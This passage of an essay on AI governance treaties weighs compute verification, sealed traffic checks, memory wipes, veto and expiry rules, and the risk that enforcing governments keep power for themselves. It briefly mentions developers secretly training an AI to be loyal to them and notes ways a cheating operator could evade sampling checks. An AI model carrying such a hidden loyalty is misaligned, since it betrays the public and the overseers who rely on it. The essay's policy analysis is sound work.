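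(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one job in a thousand is rechecked, a cheat who ran 5,000 forbidden jobs would have a 0.7% chance of going undetected. A cheat who ran only 100 would probably not be caught, so rechecking works much better against a large training run than against a few harmful conversations.

If these checks worked, they would protect people from foreign inspectors. Chinese auditors in an American data center, for example, would learn that it was running approved models but nothing about its users. The sealed system would have to leak very little data, though. At a thousand bits per second, it would take about 250 years to steal a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, but only half a minute to leak a two-page conversation.

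The checks would do much less to protect people from their own government. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to cheat, and designs the system to catch them. That suits an arms-control treaty, but the operator has to keep readable records for as long as the inspectors might ask for them, and the operator's government can demand those records. Plan A promises some users a service that keeps no records, which would be incompatible with this requirement, at least for any traffic the inspectors could sample. One participant in the debate over the AI Futures Project's plan suggested keeping only conversations that a filter flagged as hazardous, warning the user, and deleting them if they turned out to be harmless, but users would then depend on whoever controlled the filter.

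The same taps could, in principle, restrain governments. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists claims that the traffic might be used to prove, including that nobody is using approved models for domestic mass surveillance. That proof would protect citizens more directly than anything else in these designs. But the United States and China would both have to ban such surveillance first, and each would have to care whether the other complied.

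### What works in 2026

Basic measurements are further along than privacy-preserving ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible now or in the near future to verify how much compute a developer has, how much of it goes to training or inference, and where the chips are. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that with a serious effort, rival states could verify what happens in one another's data centers within a few years.

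Engineers are still testing the sealed checks on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that attaches network taps to a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns their work. According to Amodo's own progress report, as summarized in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the algorithms have advanced significantly, but several parts of a working system are "not on track": securing the computers that rerun the work, reporting the results, making sure the taps are properly installed, and auditing the sites. Nobody has begun attacking the rerunning process to look for weaknesses.

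Another useful check would wipe a chip's memory so that a secret training run could not carry its progress forward. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but a cheater could then hide data on them. Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove that it followed the rules without opening its records even to a sealed computer, but they are slower still. In one small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself.

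Governments that signed a treaty in 2027 would probably have to start with human inspectors and readable data, then switch later to sealed checks that keep the data private. Inspectors who could already read everything would have little reason to hurry the switch. A cautious treaty would therefore limit them at first to what the United Nations considers measurable, such as the number and location of chips, and forbid them to examine traffic until the sealed checks worked. Cankaya thinks such totals would not catch a determined cheat, so negotiators would have to accept weaker enforcement for a few years in exchange for more privacy.

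Monitoring could also lead to false accusations, because a software bug or a cosmic ray might keep a fingerprint from matching even if no one cheated. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. Without that agreement, the stronger government could decide for itself which explanation to believe, as the United States did with ambiguous evidence about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

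### Vetoes, expiry dates and narrow mandates

Adding a veto protects people only when it blocks something the enforcers might abuse. The Brazilian laboratory that needed approval from both Washington and Beijing faced a 19% chance of refusal. If its run could go ahead unless both governments objected, and each still had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of the run being blocked would be 0.1², or 1%. But either government alone could then allow a dangerous run by a friendly company.

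A treaty could count silence as consent for small training runs, as MIRI's September 2025 draft did. It could also require many states, including some with no AI industry, to approve any exemption for a project run by the enforcers themselves. Military action could need the same wide approval, although an emergency might not leave time for a vote, and no voting rule would physically stop a great power from attacking.

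Under MIRI's draft, either founding government can prolong the halt indefinitely. If the treaty instead expired every five years unless both renewed it, either could end it. That would better protect the public against a permanent emergency, but it would also make the halt more fragile, because as each deadline approached, each government would have a reason to prepare for a race in case the other refused to renew.

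Expiry dates often fail to end a power that officials like. Section 702 of American surveillance law lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and the collection also captures some Americans' messages. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal widened the range of companies that must cooperate, but the deadlines did force lawmakers to debate and amend the program. A treaty could set short deadlines for its most intrusive powers and longer ones for the chip register, so that a government worried about cheating would not have to extend everything at once.

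A narrow mandate would limit inspectors to answering a few listed questions. But AI changes quickly, so the list would need regular updates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the compute limit whenever a model matches an earlier level of ability using less computation. Tying changes to test results would leave the panel less discretion than the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which can update the Act's thresholds without a full parliamentary vote, though somebody would still choose the tests. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability range from twofold to sixtyfold, so a panel that wanted a much lower limit could probably find a respectable estimate to justify it.

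Cankaya's checks would also make a narrow mandate harder to keep, because they would record enough about each piece of work that officials could screen it for almost any purpose by changing the software. Cankaya sees this as an advantage, since new rules would not need new hardware. His examples of uses to ban include fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with biological weapons. Both powers would have to agree to any addition to such a list, so neither could use it against the other, but they could still add something they both disliked, such as helping dissidents avoid censorship.

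Public reporting can catch what official checks miss, because outsiders can expose things that both governments would prefer to hide. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supports Plan A's publication rule partly because developers might otherwise secretly train an AI to be loyal to them, and armies and governments might then come to rely on it. The writer thinks the rule is unlikely to survive, since companies would lose valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The likely substitute is outside auditors, some working inside the companies. Auditors can catch a hidden loyalty, but the public then has to trust them and whoever decides what they may publish.

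Neither reports on research nor auditors would show whether the police were reading people's conversations. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that American domestic governance is an especially uncertain part of the plan and asks others to improve it.

### The nearby plan without safeguards

A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan raised an objection that applies to all these safeguards. For any plan X that makes AI safer while spreading power, there is a plan X* that differs only in letting the governments and companies carrying it out keep the power. They would prefer X*, so they would implement it instead. The reader compared hoping otherwise to hoping that several hostile superintelligences would each seek human allies. In both cases, the parties that already hold power can bargain among themselves and leave everybody else out.

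The reader accepted that there might be a plan whose implementers could not collude, but didn't see one. A well-informed public could also insist on the safeguards, but the reader was very pessimistic about this because American voters usually choose between two candidates they dislike and rarely get to choose a detailed policy.

The objection is strong, but it assumes that dropping a safeguard costs the implementers nothing. Often it would cost them the deal, because a rival relies on the same safeguard:

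| Safeguard | Who loses if the enforcers drop it | What the losers could do |
|---|---|---|
| The same limit for both powers | The other power | Leave and race |
| Foreign auditors in data centers | The other power | Leave and race |
| Signatures that cover every chip | Whoever the switch could then target | Refuse to buy the new chips |
| Published research | The public, smaller states and, partly, the other power | Complain, or demand private inspections instead |
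| Votes for smaller states | Smaller states | Little, unless they make essential equipment |
| Record-free service | Users | Vote or sue |

The safeguards in the upper rows could survive in X* because Washington and Beijing each need them against the other. The safeguards in the lower rows depend on people who could not break up the deal. One response to this objection is to make the lower safeguards necessary to the great powers too. For example, if inspectors received evidence only through the sealed checks, a government could not abandon the checks' privacy protection without losing its view of its rival. Votes for the Netherlands and Taiwan would be easier to enforce than votes for Portugal, because no one can make the most advanced chips without Dutch and Taiwanese companies.

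Limits built into chips also take longer to change than limits written into law. Congress can amend a law in a week, but replacing the locks on millions of chips would take years, and rivals would notice. This is a reason to prefer Buterin's signature scheme to a promise not to discriminate, provided buyers can verify the locks.

Kokotajlo argues in defense that every other path is also open to abuse. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choose between a plan with weak safeguards and one with stronger ones. A better reply is that X* comes in degrees. A government that dropped the record-free service but kept the published research and foreign auditors would have more power than Plan A is meant to allow, but still much less than a company that won a race alone.

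### Removing the chips

The reader who raised the objection thinks only Plan S, the full shutdown, can avoid concentrating power. If nobody has the chips to run advanced AI, nobody can decide who gets them or monitor what people do with them.

One supporter proposes that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of the AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also break up the engineering teams so that the knowledge faded. Governments would then mainly have to watch for new factories, which are enormous and depend on rare suppliers. This would be much easier than tracking algorithms around the world, and officials would have no reason to monitor ordinary users.

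The costs are very large. The supporter expects a huge stock market crash and expensive compensation for companies, but little effect outside the AI industry. That last expectation seems too optimistic, since TSMC's advanced factories also make processors for phones and computers. People would also lose useful AI in medicine and science, and its possible help against pandemics.

Plan S also has its own X*. Armed forces would ask to keep a reserve for national security, and the reserve would become more valuable as governments destroyed everyone else's chips. If governments destroyed 99% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, about 160,000 would remain. A secret store the size of Huawei's Horinger site would then equal half of the world's declared AI compute.

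Somebody would also have to stop countries from rebuilding, by force if necessary. The enforcers' power would be narrower than under a cap, because they would control no working data centers and have no users to watch. But they would still decide who had broken the rules, and they would probably be the same two governments.
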